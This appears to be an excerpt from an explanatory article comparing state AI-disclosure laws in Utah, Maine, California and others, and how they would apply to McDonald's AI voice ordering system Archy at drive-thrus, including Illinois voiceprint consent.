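| State | What the law requires | Does it reach a drive-thru? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | A business that uses generative AI in a consumer sale must disclose it if the customer clearly asks | Yes, if the customer asks |
| Maine | A business must give clear notice if its software could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Yes, if the voice is convincing enough |
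| California | A business may not use an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something | Probably not, because the law covers online communication |

Utah's rule took effect in 2024, and the state narrowed it in 2025. It would require a truthful answer if a customer asked, "Am I talking to a real person?", but it would not require telling customers who don't ask. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, covers both spoken and written conversation. Whether it requires a notice depends on how human the voice sounds. Carpenter immediately recognized the earlier system as automated, but a more natural voice could fool more people.

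Colorado passed a broader disclosure requirement in 2024 but postponed it, and it does not appear to be in force yet. New York and California also have rules for companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social or emotional conversation rather than taking food orders. Illinois does not seem to have a general disclosure law covering the test restaurants.

If McDonald's expands Archy nationwide, the simplest way to comply would be to use the same greeting everywhere, such as "Hi, I'm Archy, an AI assistant." The greeting would take about two seconds, and the order screen could repeat the notice. Neither would count as consent to a voiceprint in Illinois, where the customer would still have to sign a release.
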